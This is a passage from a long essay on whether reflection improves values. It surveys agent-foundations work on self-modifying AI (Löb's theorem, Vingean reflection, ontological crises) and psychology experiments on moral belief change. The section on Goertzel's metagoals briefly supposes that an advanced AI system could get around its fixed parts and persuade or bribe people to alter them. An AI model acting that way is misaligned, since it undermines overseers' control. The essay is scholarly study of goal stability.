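5. Since S is provable, P is true, and the system has proved P.

A system that could prove that everything it proves is true would also prove any claim, including "0 = 1". So a consistent system can never prove that about itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 why this matters for an agent that wants to improve itself. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, and is considering building a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem rules out such a proof if the successor uses the same logic. The agent could approve a successor that used a weaker logic, but that successor could then only approve one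 whose logic was weaker still.

This *Löbian obstacle* has partial workarounds. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of logical strength. The paper also suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

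The theorem may also matter for people, even though they seldom prove anything about their values. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the most common logical models of knowledge and belief have the same problem. These models describe agents who believe everything that follows from their beliefs and know what they believe. If such an agent can also form sentences about its own beliefs and is certain that those beliefs are consistent, its beliefs end up inconsistent. People can avoid this by being less than certain. A woman can believe with good reason that most of her values are sound without being able to guarantee that they all are.

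### Beliefs about oneself that come true

A version of Löb's theorem, due to Andrew Critch, holds even for reasoners that can only use proofs up to a limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses it to study a program that cooperates only if it can find a short enough proof that the other player will cooperate. The theorem implies that when the program plays against a copy of itself, both searches succeed if the length limit is high enough, so the two copies cooperate.

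Proofs that make themselves true can also lead an agent to choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. It takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that taking the $5 would earn it $5 and taking the $10 would earn it nothing, in which case it takes the $5. If it takes the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in ordinary logic, because it doesn't take the $10. The agent can work out that a proof of the claim would make the claim true, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the claim, and given enough time it always takes the $5. Other designs can avoid the mistake in simple cases, but adding a little uncertainty often doesn't help.

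In a less formal example, a robot is confident that it always turns left unless a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. It concludes that if it turned right, that would mean its circuits were damaged, so it keeps turning left. People can reason about their values in the same way. A man who is sure that only a breakdown could make him leave his church may treat every doubt as a symptom, and so never learn what he would think of another life if he were well.

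### Trusting a mind one cannot predict

People often rely on their later selves without predicting exactly what they will do. A driver plans the route to a new city but not each turn of the wheel. *Vingean reflection*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, means reasoning about a mind whose choices one can't predict in detail, such as a more intelligent future self. An agent that does this has to avoid the Löbian obstacle without trusting its later selves blindly, because with blind trust it may put off a task for ever, each time confident that a later self will do it.

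Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, say that an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. Their agents maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs, which avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. In the simplest case, an agent chooses its response to every possible situation at once. It then has no reason to modify itself, as long as outcomes depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because no realistic agent could choose all its responses in advance.

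In their most realistic result, the agent knows only that its later choices will follow its present decision rule, not what they will be. It must still be able to estimate how good a later choice will be as accurately as if it knew the choice, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is. Each self-modification can also change the agent's response to only one situation. They hope to relax this condition, but expect some limit to remain for agents that learn, because an agent never sees all the consequences of changing itself permanently.

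Avoiding such strong assumptions requires a theory of agents that are unsure what follows from their own beliefs. Someone who hasn't calculated a distant digit of π might reasonably give each of the ten possibilities a probability of 0.1, although the definition of π allows only one. *Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, treats such probabilities like prices in a market. Imaginary traders bet on mathematical claims, and the prices must adjust so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a fixed amount. Over time, this leads to sensible probabilities, including those about the agent's own beliefs. But Demski and colleagues point out that early on the probabilities can be almost anything, so an agent shouldn't bind itself to what it would have chosen before it had time to think.

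Callard's music student is in a similar position. She can't yet hear what a trained listener hears, so she has to trust a later self whose judgements she can't predict. But the agents in these theorems judge their later selves by their present goals, while the student wants her later self to judge her. If she could prove that she would care about exactly the same things after the class, she would have a reason not to take it. These theorems can help an agent keep its values as it becomes more capable, but they don't cover an agent that hopes to acquire better ones.

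### Testing each change automatically

An agent might instead run a test on every proposed change to itself. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that if a change can turn the agent into any program, no automatic test that always gives an answer can accept every improvement and reject everything else. For any such test, someone could write a program that runs the test on itself, then fails at its task if the test accepts it and succeeds if the test rejects it, so the test gives the wrong answer in both cases.

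Adding randomness to the test doesn't solve the problem. Keeping the test secret makes the troublesome program harder to write, but the test would still misjudge it. A test that requires proof of improvement never accepts a bad change if its logic is sound, but it misses infinitely many good ones. The theorems apply only to fully automatic tests, so Moser and colleagues leave open what an agent could achieve by also consulting a person.

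An automatic test can work if the number of candidates and the time allowed for each are fixed. It then finds a candidate that scores better within the time limit whenever there is one. But the score can rise while the agent gets worse. Suppose an agent can complete ten tasks, all too slowly for the test to count. Each update makes it fast enough at one task but unable to do another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, but it can complete only five tasks.

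The same thing could happen to a man who reviews his life every month and keeps only the changes that have already improved it. He might give up friendships and skills that take years to develop, and approve of each change at the next review. Moser and colleagues suggest an occasional test with a much longer time limit, which for him would mean looking back over ten years. He would still need to know what counts as better, which their model takes as given.

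### When small errors grow

Everitt and colleagues proved that self-modification does no harm if the agent always chooses perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied four kinds of limitation that break this assumption, and calculated how much each could reduce the agent's performance in the worst case.

As in Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent gains at most 1 unit of utility per step and discounts later steps by a factor γ, so with γ = 0.9 it can expect at most 10 units from any point onwards. The first three rows below use this γ and an error ε of 0.01. In the last row, the agent uses γ = 0.9 when the correct value is 0.99, under which it could gain at most 100 units.

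| Limitation | Formula for the worst loss | Worst loss in the example | Does the possible loss grow over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses slightly worse than the best option | ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t, up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at first, 0.1 after 22 steps, 10 after 66 | Yes, exponentially |
| Has a slightly wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 | No |
| Has slightly wrong beliefs about the world | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 | No |
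| Cares too little about the future | Depends on both values of γ | 87 out of 100 | No |

Small errors in an agent's choices can grow because the agent discounts the future. A loss of 10 units that begins 66 steps from now matters to it about as much as losing 0.01 units immediately. So an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 might modify itself in a way that ruins everything after those 66 steps. By the time the loss arrives, the agent may no longer follow the rule that would have prevented it. If the same agent couldn't modify itself, it would never do more than 0.01 worse than its best option.

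The other three agents choose perfectly according to what they believe and value, so they never accept a change that looks worse to them. The impatient agent can still lose a great deal, since it may prefer seven good years followed by nothing to seven bad years followed by endless good ones. Self-modification doesn't add to that loss. An agent with slightly wrong values will keep acting on them, which is safe if the error is small but doesn't correct it.

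These figures are all worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it, and they don't say how often agents would do so badly. The growing loss matters only if the distant future is as important as the present. An agent that discounts the future because it cares less about it has lost almost nothing by its own present standards. But many people neglect the distant future only because it is hard to think about. For example, someone might take a job that will slowly make him callous, because each year's change seems too small to worry about.

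An agent may not be able to protect itself fully by learning about its own limitations. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a *self-modelling agent*, which learns from its history to predict the values it will calculate for its actions. Such an agent could in principle notice that it judges badly when it has little time, and slow down. But Tětek and colleagues point out that when an agent thinks about its own errors, its thinking may contain errors of the same size. Hibbard similarly argues that agents that rely on logical proof still have to assume some initial probabilities about the world, so what they prove about it is no more reliable than a statistical estimate.

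### When the thing an agent values disappears

A bounded agent starts with a simplified picture of the world and may have to replace it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines what happens if the agent's values were defined in terms of the old picture. For example, an agent might aim to keep the atoms in a room moving at a certain average speed, and then adopt quantum physics, where atoms are no longer clearly defined objects. It has to work out what its goal means in the new picture before it can make plans. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, because an ontology is an account of what exists.

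*Ontological crisis*, an entry on the site LessWrong, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Suppose her final end was to do God's will. The test described earlier for a change in final ends was to imagine telling her former self the new facts and asking what she would do. Here the test may give no answer, because she never considered what to want if there was no God.

De Blanc proposes translating an agent's old values into its new model of the world. In his example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five. A computer program searches for a way to match the positions in the two models so that each model predicts as accurately as possible what the agent will see and where it will move according to the other. Each new position then gets the value of the old one it matches, or an average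 if it matches more than one.

In the best of ten runs, the new end positions matched the old ones, and the new middle position matched each of the old middle positions with a probability of about a half. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If it had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, it would now value the second position fully and the third about half as much. This second result is less clearly right, because the agent's original goal didn't involve being halfway there.

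de Blanc says that the method is improvised and would take too much computation for large models. It also matches things by how they behave, which may not be why the agent cared about them. The former believer used to pray for her dead mother. The closest thing in her new life might be to sit quietly and think about her mother once a week. That preserves the value if the point of praying was to stay close to her, but not if the point was to help her. To know which it was, the woman has to work out why she cared.

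Many changes in people's picture of the world cause no such crisis. Demski and Garrabrant note that everything people value seems to exist at the level of tables, chairs and friends. Learning what friends are made of doesn't give anyone a reason to stop caring about them. What should happen to a value is less clear when the everyday picture itself changes.

### Changing goals at a controlled pace

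An agent that can't be sure a new value is an improvement might at least control how fast its values change, but a few results suggest that how it changes matters too. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) discusses a conflict between changing oneself to do better now and staying able to learn. The usual guarantees that a learner will generalise correctly hold only if there is a limit to how complex its models can become. Suppose a man adds an exception to his principles whenever they give an answer he dislikes. He can make them fit every judgement he has made, but they won't help him judge the next case. If a friend corrects him, he will only add another exception.

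In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) proposes giving advanced AI systems *metagoals*, which are goals about how their other goals may change. Some metagoals would keep a system's main goals nearly constant, and others would let them change at a moderate pace. He doubts that engineers could simply make some parts of a system unchangeable, because the adaptable parts would often find ways around the fixed ones, and the system might persuade or bribe people to alter the fixed parts.

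His main tool is a theorem about *contractions*, procedures that bring any two starting points closer together by at least some fixed proportion each time. Repeating a contraction leads to the same final state from any starting point. Suppose the man in the shop sets the share of his spare money he gives away each year by halving last year's share and adding 20 percentage points. If he starts by giving nothing, he will give 20%, then 30%, then 35%. If he starts by giving everything, he will give 70%, then 55%, then 47.5%. Either way, the share gets closer and closer to 40%.

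Goertzel compares stable goals of this kind to Rawls's reflective equilibrium. He also uses a second theorem, which guarantees a stable state under weaker conditions but gives no general method for finding it. He presents his arguments as sketches. He suggests that a system could combine the two kinds of metagoal, letting its goals develop when it can foresee the results fairly well and otherwise holding them steady.

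This would protect an agent from sudden changes, which is useful if it can't examine each one thoroughly. But whether a procedure settles depends on how it works, and a limited agent may not know enough about itself to tell. Even a procedure that settles may give the wrong result. If the man had added 5 percentage points each year instead of 20, he would have ended up at 10% just as reliably, and the theorem gives him no reason to prefer either.

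## What reflection does to values in practice

A man who adopts a rule for how much to give knows that the rule will change how much he gives. Whether people change their values by thinking about them is an empirical question, and the best-known answer in moral psychology is that they seldom do.

### Lawyers and judges

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, argued that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people then look for reasons to support them. He compared someone defending a moral judgement to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge seeking the truth. Earlier researchers had found that people who oppose abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception, and had inferred that the belief explains the judgement. Haidt pointed out that the judgement might equally explain the belief. In an earlier study, he and his colleagues asked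 Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants agreed that nobody was hurt, yet they usually called the acts wrong. How much it would bother them to watch the acts predicted their verdicts better than what they said about harm.

Haidt still gives reasoning some influence. He thinks that people change one another's judgements by argument, mainly because a good argument triggers a new intuition in the listener. People can also change their own minds, by imagining someone else's position or by logic alone. He expects logic to succeed mostly when the first intuition is weak. When the intuition is strong, he expects a "dual attitude", in which the person states the reasoned conclusion but keeps the old intuitive judgement. The man in the shop might then say that he ought not to buy the suit but still feel that buying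 it is fine.

In *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, Fine (2006) replied that private reasoning can interrupt an intuition before it becomes a judgement. In one experiment she describes, Thompson and colleagues made people think of good or bad character traits and then asked them to form an impression of somebody. Most read those traits into the person's behaviour. People who wanted to be accurate avoided this if their full attention was free, but not if they had to rehearse a string of digits. Automatic processes don't need attention, so Fine infers that the successful participants had resisted the first impression by conscious effort.

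Fine also thinks that people can retrain their intuitions. Monteith and Voils studied people with little prejudice, some of whom admitted that they sometimes reacted to minorities in ways they thought they shouldn't. Those who admitted this rated racist jokes more favourably when distracted. The others disliked the jokes just as much when distracted, and Fine suggests that their disapproval may have become automatic through practice. But the researchers compared two groups instead of following people over time, so some of the second group may never have had the unwanted reaction.

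Fine makes a good case that reasoning does more than Haidt allows. However, the people in these experiments corrected their reactions by a standard they already accepted, such as accuracy or fairness, and nobody asked them to consider whether fairness was worth caring about.

### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Starting in 1966, the psychologist Milton Rokeach and his colleagues at Michigan State University tried to change people's values by making them aware of inconsistencies they had not noticed in themselves. *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (McLellan, 1974) describes the procedure. Students ranked 18 values, including freedom and equality, and guessed how other students would rank them. The experimenter then showed them that 298 students at the university had, on average, ranked freedom first and equality eleventh, and said this suggested that those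 students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's.

Next, the students stated their own position on the civil rights movement and saw a second table, which showed that opponents of the movement valued freedom highly and equality very little, while activists ranked equality even higher than freedom. The experimenter suggested that the opponents wanted freedom only for themselves. The students compared the table with their own rankings and said which of those they were dissatisfied with. A control group only ranked the values.

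Rokeach tested the students again after three weeks, three to five months, and 15 to 17 months. Those who went through the procedure generally ranked both freedom and equality higher than before, and the control group showed no similar change. At the two later tests, the racial attitudes of the students who went through the procedure had also become more egalitarian than those of the control group. Researchers observed some of these students' behaviour for up to 21 months and found they were more likely to do things like join the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. These are large claims for one session with a questionnaire, but few other experiments on value change have followed people for so long.

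According to Rokeach, a student who thinks of himself as fair-minded is dissatisfied to find that he ranks equality low, so he ranks it higher. The student could also have removed the conflict by deciding that he was less fair-minded than he'd thought. McLellan thinks experimenters can't easily bring that about, because they can only appeal to a self-image that society has already taught. If so, the procedure tests one value against a more deeply held one, as reflective equilibrium would recommend, but leaves the deeper one unchanged.

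McLellan also tested 300 students to find out which parts of the procedure mattered. Four weeks later, neither value had changed significantly among students who had not seen their peers' rankings, or among those who had seen them without the experimenter's interpretation. Leaving out the students' own rankings did not prevent a significant change. McLellan concluded that it is hard to change values by mere suggestion, since the interpretation had failed without the evidence about peers.

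That is a fair conclusion, but it also means that the students did not revise their values by introspection alone. The experimenter had to tell them what their rankings meant, and that interpretation was open to dispute. A student who wanted everyone to be equally free might have ranked equality low because he took it to mean equal incomes. If he then moved it up because the experimenter had linked it to civil rights, he may have changed only his understanding of the word.

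The subject of the message mattered too. In a thesis on the same method, Brown replaced freedom with happiness and civil rights with labour unions. The students who received this version did not differ from the control group on any measure, but replacing only freedom with happiness had an effect. The two arguments have the same form, so the students can't have been responding to form alone. Perhaps they thought that a decent person had to support civil rights but could take either side about unions.

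*Value self-confrontation as a method to aid in weight loss* describes a trial with 87 overweight adults, based on an earlier finding that people who succeed in losing weight value wisdom more than happiness. Those who went through self-confrontation lost more weight over two months than people in a discussion group or people who received no treatment, and the difference lasted another year. They also came to rank wisdom higher relative to happiness. They probably benefited from losing weight, but it is much less clear that anyone should care less about happiness. The experimenters promoted that change in values because it helps people diet.

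### One counterexample, and the order of the cases

Rokeach's students had an experimenter to interpret their conflict for them. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) tested whether people would revise a principle without such help. Most people agree that in matters of life and death one should always do whatever it takes to save the most lives. Most also think that a surgeon must not kill one patient to give his organs to five others. In the first experiment, 195 people judged a series of stories, and for half the participants the last story was the surgeon case. This half then agreed less with the principle than the control group did, and the difference remained about six hours later.

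In the second experiment, with 373 people, some participants read about the surgeon in the morning and first rated the principle that evening. They too agreed with it less than people who had not read the story. If one person were drawn at random from each of these two groups, the one who had not read it would agree more strongly about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So some people seem to have revised the principle when they read the story, before anyone had asked them about it.

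Only about a third of the participants in each experiment came back for the evening session, although those who dropped out had given similar ratings in the morning. Six hours is also a short time for judging whether a change in moral conviction lasts. As Horne and colleagues acknowledge, people may not have realised at first that "whatever means necessary" included killing an innocent person. Someone who agrees less with the statement once she realises this has clarified her view, and may always have thought such killings were wrong.

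Other experiments suggest a less flattering description of the same behaviour. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. They later found that the order effect was no smaller when philosophers had to pause and consider other versions of a case before answering, or among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion.

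A philosopher who rejects a principle after reading a counterexample has done what Horne and colleagues' participants did. But if she would have kept it after reading the same cases in another order, her revision depends partly on chance. Rawls's point that the order of reflection matters seems to hold even for people who have studied the arguments for years. An agent can partly protect itself by going through the cases again in reverse order. If it reaches a different conclusion, it should be less confident in both conclusions.

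### An ethics class and what students ate afterwards

People can give up a principle in a questionnaire without acting differently. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) measured what students bought. The researchers divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes into two groups. One group read an article by James Rachels against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could watch a video that included footage of factory farms. The other did the same with Peter Singer's argument for giving to charity instead of buying luxuries.

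Cokelet and Singer expected the students who had discussed meat to buy less of it. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, because he and Joshua Rust had found that ethics professors were more likely than other professors to condemn eating meat but reported eating it about as often. The ethicists also behaved no better on many other measures, including giving to charity, answering students' emails and returning library books.

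Schwitzgebel was wrong about the students. In a questionnaire about a week later, 43% of those who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, against 29% of the other group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat stayed at 52% in the other group but fell from 52% to 45% among students who had discussed meat, a drop of about one meat purchase in eight. The effect lasted at least several weeks and showed no sign of fading. Only one student appeared to have become a vegetarian, so many students must have cut down a little.

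The reason the students cut down is harder to establish. Students who condemned factory-farmed meat more strongly bought only slightly less of it (a correlation of −0.13), so a change of moral opinion can't explain much of the difference in purchases. The students may have followed the argument, been upset by the video, or started to see vegetarian food as normal. All the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians, and some told their students so. When the researchers gave students $10 vouchers for one restaurant, 10% of each group bought a vegetarian meal, though few students used the vouchers.

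*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a second study, in which the teaching assistants had a variety of diets and only half of the students were shown the video. The share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42% among students who took the classes, but stayed constant among those who had not. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. The video made no difference to students' opinions, although it may have increased the effect on their purchases. So the reading and discussion can change opinions without shocking pictures.

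The change may not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe a study by Jalil and colleagues, who taught economics students about the effects of meat on the climate and health. The share of the students' purchased meals that contained meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year.

Of the people in these experiments, the students who read Singer are the most like the man in the shop. They were no more inclined than the students who read about meat to call luxury spending unethical, and they were less likely to say they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries (−0.33 against 0.04, on a scale from −3 to +3). They may have resented being challenged. They may also have understood the question better, because Singer counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury and many of them would not have thought of it as one. If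 so, reflection showed them what the principle would require them to give up, and those who then decided not to follow it did not necessarily reason badly.

### Trusting intuition less

Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, surveyed 137 Princeton students of moral philosophy and 62 other students at the start and end of a semester. The students gave their views on 12 controversies, such as abortion, the death penalty and buying luxuries instead of giving to charity, and rated how far each view rested on intuition and how far on deliberation. The philosophy students' views moved a quarter of a point more on a seven-point scale, and these students were more likely to switch sides.

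Both accounts of moral judgement predicted part of the result. The philosophy students said they now deliberated more and relied less on intuition, but only relying less on intuition was associated with a change of view. Students who deliberated more became more confident. Oktar and colleagues suggest that arguments change people's minds mainly by making them doubt an intuition. That would suit philosophers who want people to weigh their intuitions by their reliability.

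However, the evidence is weaker than it looks. Students chose whether to take the course, and they rated for themselves what their judgements rested on, a kind of self-report that Nisbett and Wilson gave reasons to distrust. The researchers also had half of the philosophy students reflect each week on how intuition can bias people. This made little or no detectable difference, although the study may have been too small to find one. Oktar and colleagues also measured how far views moved, not whether they moved in a good direction, so a student who came to support the death penalty would count the same as one who came to oppose it.

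### When analysing one's reasons does harm

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did about the jams agreed less with experts' ratings than students who simply rated them. In a second study, 243 students considered which courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither.

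The usual explanation is that people notice the reasons that are easiest to put into words. JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, a teaching demonstration of the experiment, says that participants probably attended to salient but irrelevant features. A student who likes a jam for its taste may talk about its lumps, decide that lumps are bad, and lower his rating. He then believes his own explanation, as did the people who defended a photograph they had not chosen.

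Expert tasters may not know what a particular student enjoys, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) measured later satisfaction instead. People chose a poster to take home, some after thinking about why they liked or disliked the posters. Those who had analysed their reasons tended to choose a different kind of poster from the others, and were less satisfied with it three weeks later. Their original preferences seem to have returned once they no longer had those reasons in mind.

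Small experiments of this kind call for some caution. In 2013, Fernbach and colleagues reported that people's political views became more moderate after they tried to explain how a policy works. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes three attempts to replicate that work, each with 306 to 405 people, in which none of the key effects was statistically significant. The 2013 claim about reflection was a different one, but it had seemed about as well supported.

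Tastes in jam and posters are also very different from final ends, and most of these participants were asking the observer's question of why they felt as they did. The students who evaluated every feature of every course were closer to deliberating in Moran's sense, but they too moved away from expert opinion. They may have given weight to trivial features because they were asked about them. The man in the shop could make the same mistake if he listed 20 differences between the two children and felt obliged to count them all.

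### Five measures of improvement

Researchers have used several criteria to judge whether a change in values was real or worthwhile, but a change for the worse could satisfy each of them.

| Measure | Where researchers used it | How a bad change could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Rokeach; Horne and colleagues | A man who wants freedom only for himself stops thinking of himself as fair |
| Stability | Rokeach; Horne and colleagues | A recruit to a sect still believes its teaching ten years later |
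| Agreement with experts | Wilson and Schooler | A student adopts a prejudice that the experts share |
| Later satisfaction | Wilson and colleagues | Aneri, having learned to value conformity, is content to conform |
| Behaviour | Schwitzgebel and colleagues | A convert to a cruel cause works for it every day |

Using all five together would help, because a change that fails several is probably not a considered one. A student who gives up meat for a week, regrets it and can't say why she did it has not really revised her values. But the sect recruit could pass all five if the experts were the sect's own elders. A researcher who excludes the elders has to judge whose opinion counts, and so takes a side in the dispute over what makes a value correct.

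Schwitzgebel and colleagues openly took a side on what counts as an improvement. They chose meat as their topic partly because most philosophers who write about it think that eating less factory-farmed meat is at least morally better, so good reflection should lead students to eat less of it, if it changes what they eat at all. Any reader can learn from the receipts that a class on ethics changes what people do, and those who accept the philosophers' consensus can also count the fall in meat purchases as an improvement.

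### What a decisive study would need

The most useful study would separate the effect of good reasons from the effects of whatever accompanies them, such as the teacher's manner and the order of cases. Researchers could recruit people who already wonder whether they give enough to strangers and randomly assign them to three kinds of class. In the first, a teacher would present the best arguments on both sides. In the second, the same teacher would be just as friendly and enthusiastic but would use arguments with an obvious logical error. The third would discuss something unrelated. Researchers would also vary the order of cases within each kind of class.

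If the bad arguments worked as well as the good ones, the teacher's manner or the company of other students would probably be responsible for the change. If the good arguments had more effect, and people reached similar views whatever order the arguments came in, their values would be responding to reasons. The researchers should record gifts of the participants' own money for several years, since the effect on meat purchases in Jalil and colleagues' study faded within a year. They would also need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the share who give such as 52% versus 45%.

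That would show whether reflection responds to reasons, but not whether it leads to better values. To test the second, researchers need cases where nearly everyone agrees on the answer. They could study whether structured reflection helps members of violent gangs or racist movements to leave, and whether it ever leads outsiders to join. If it led people out much more often than in, that would be a reason to trust it on disputed questions.

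Even in this test, a gang member might be yielding to social pressure rather than to the arguments, because almost everyone he meets outside the gang already thinks he should leave. The researchers would learn more from people who came to reject a practice through reflection while most people around them still approved of it, as the first opponents of slavery did, but they can't assign anyone to that condition.
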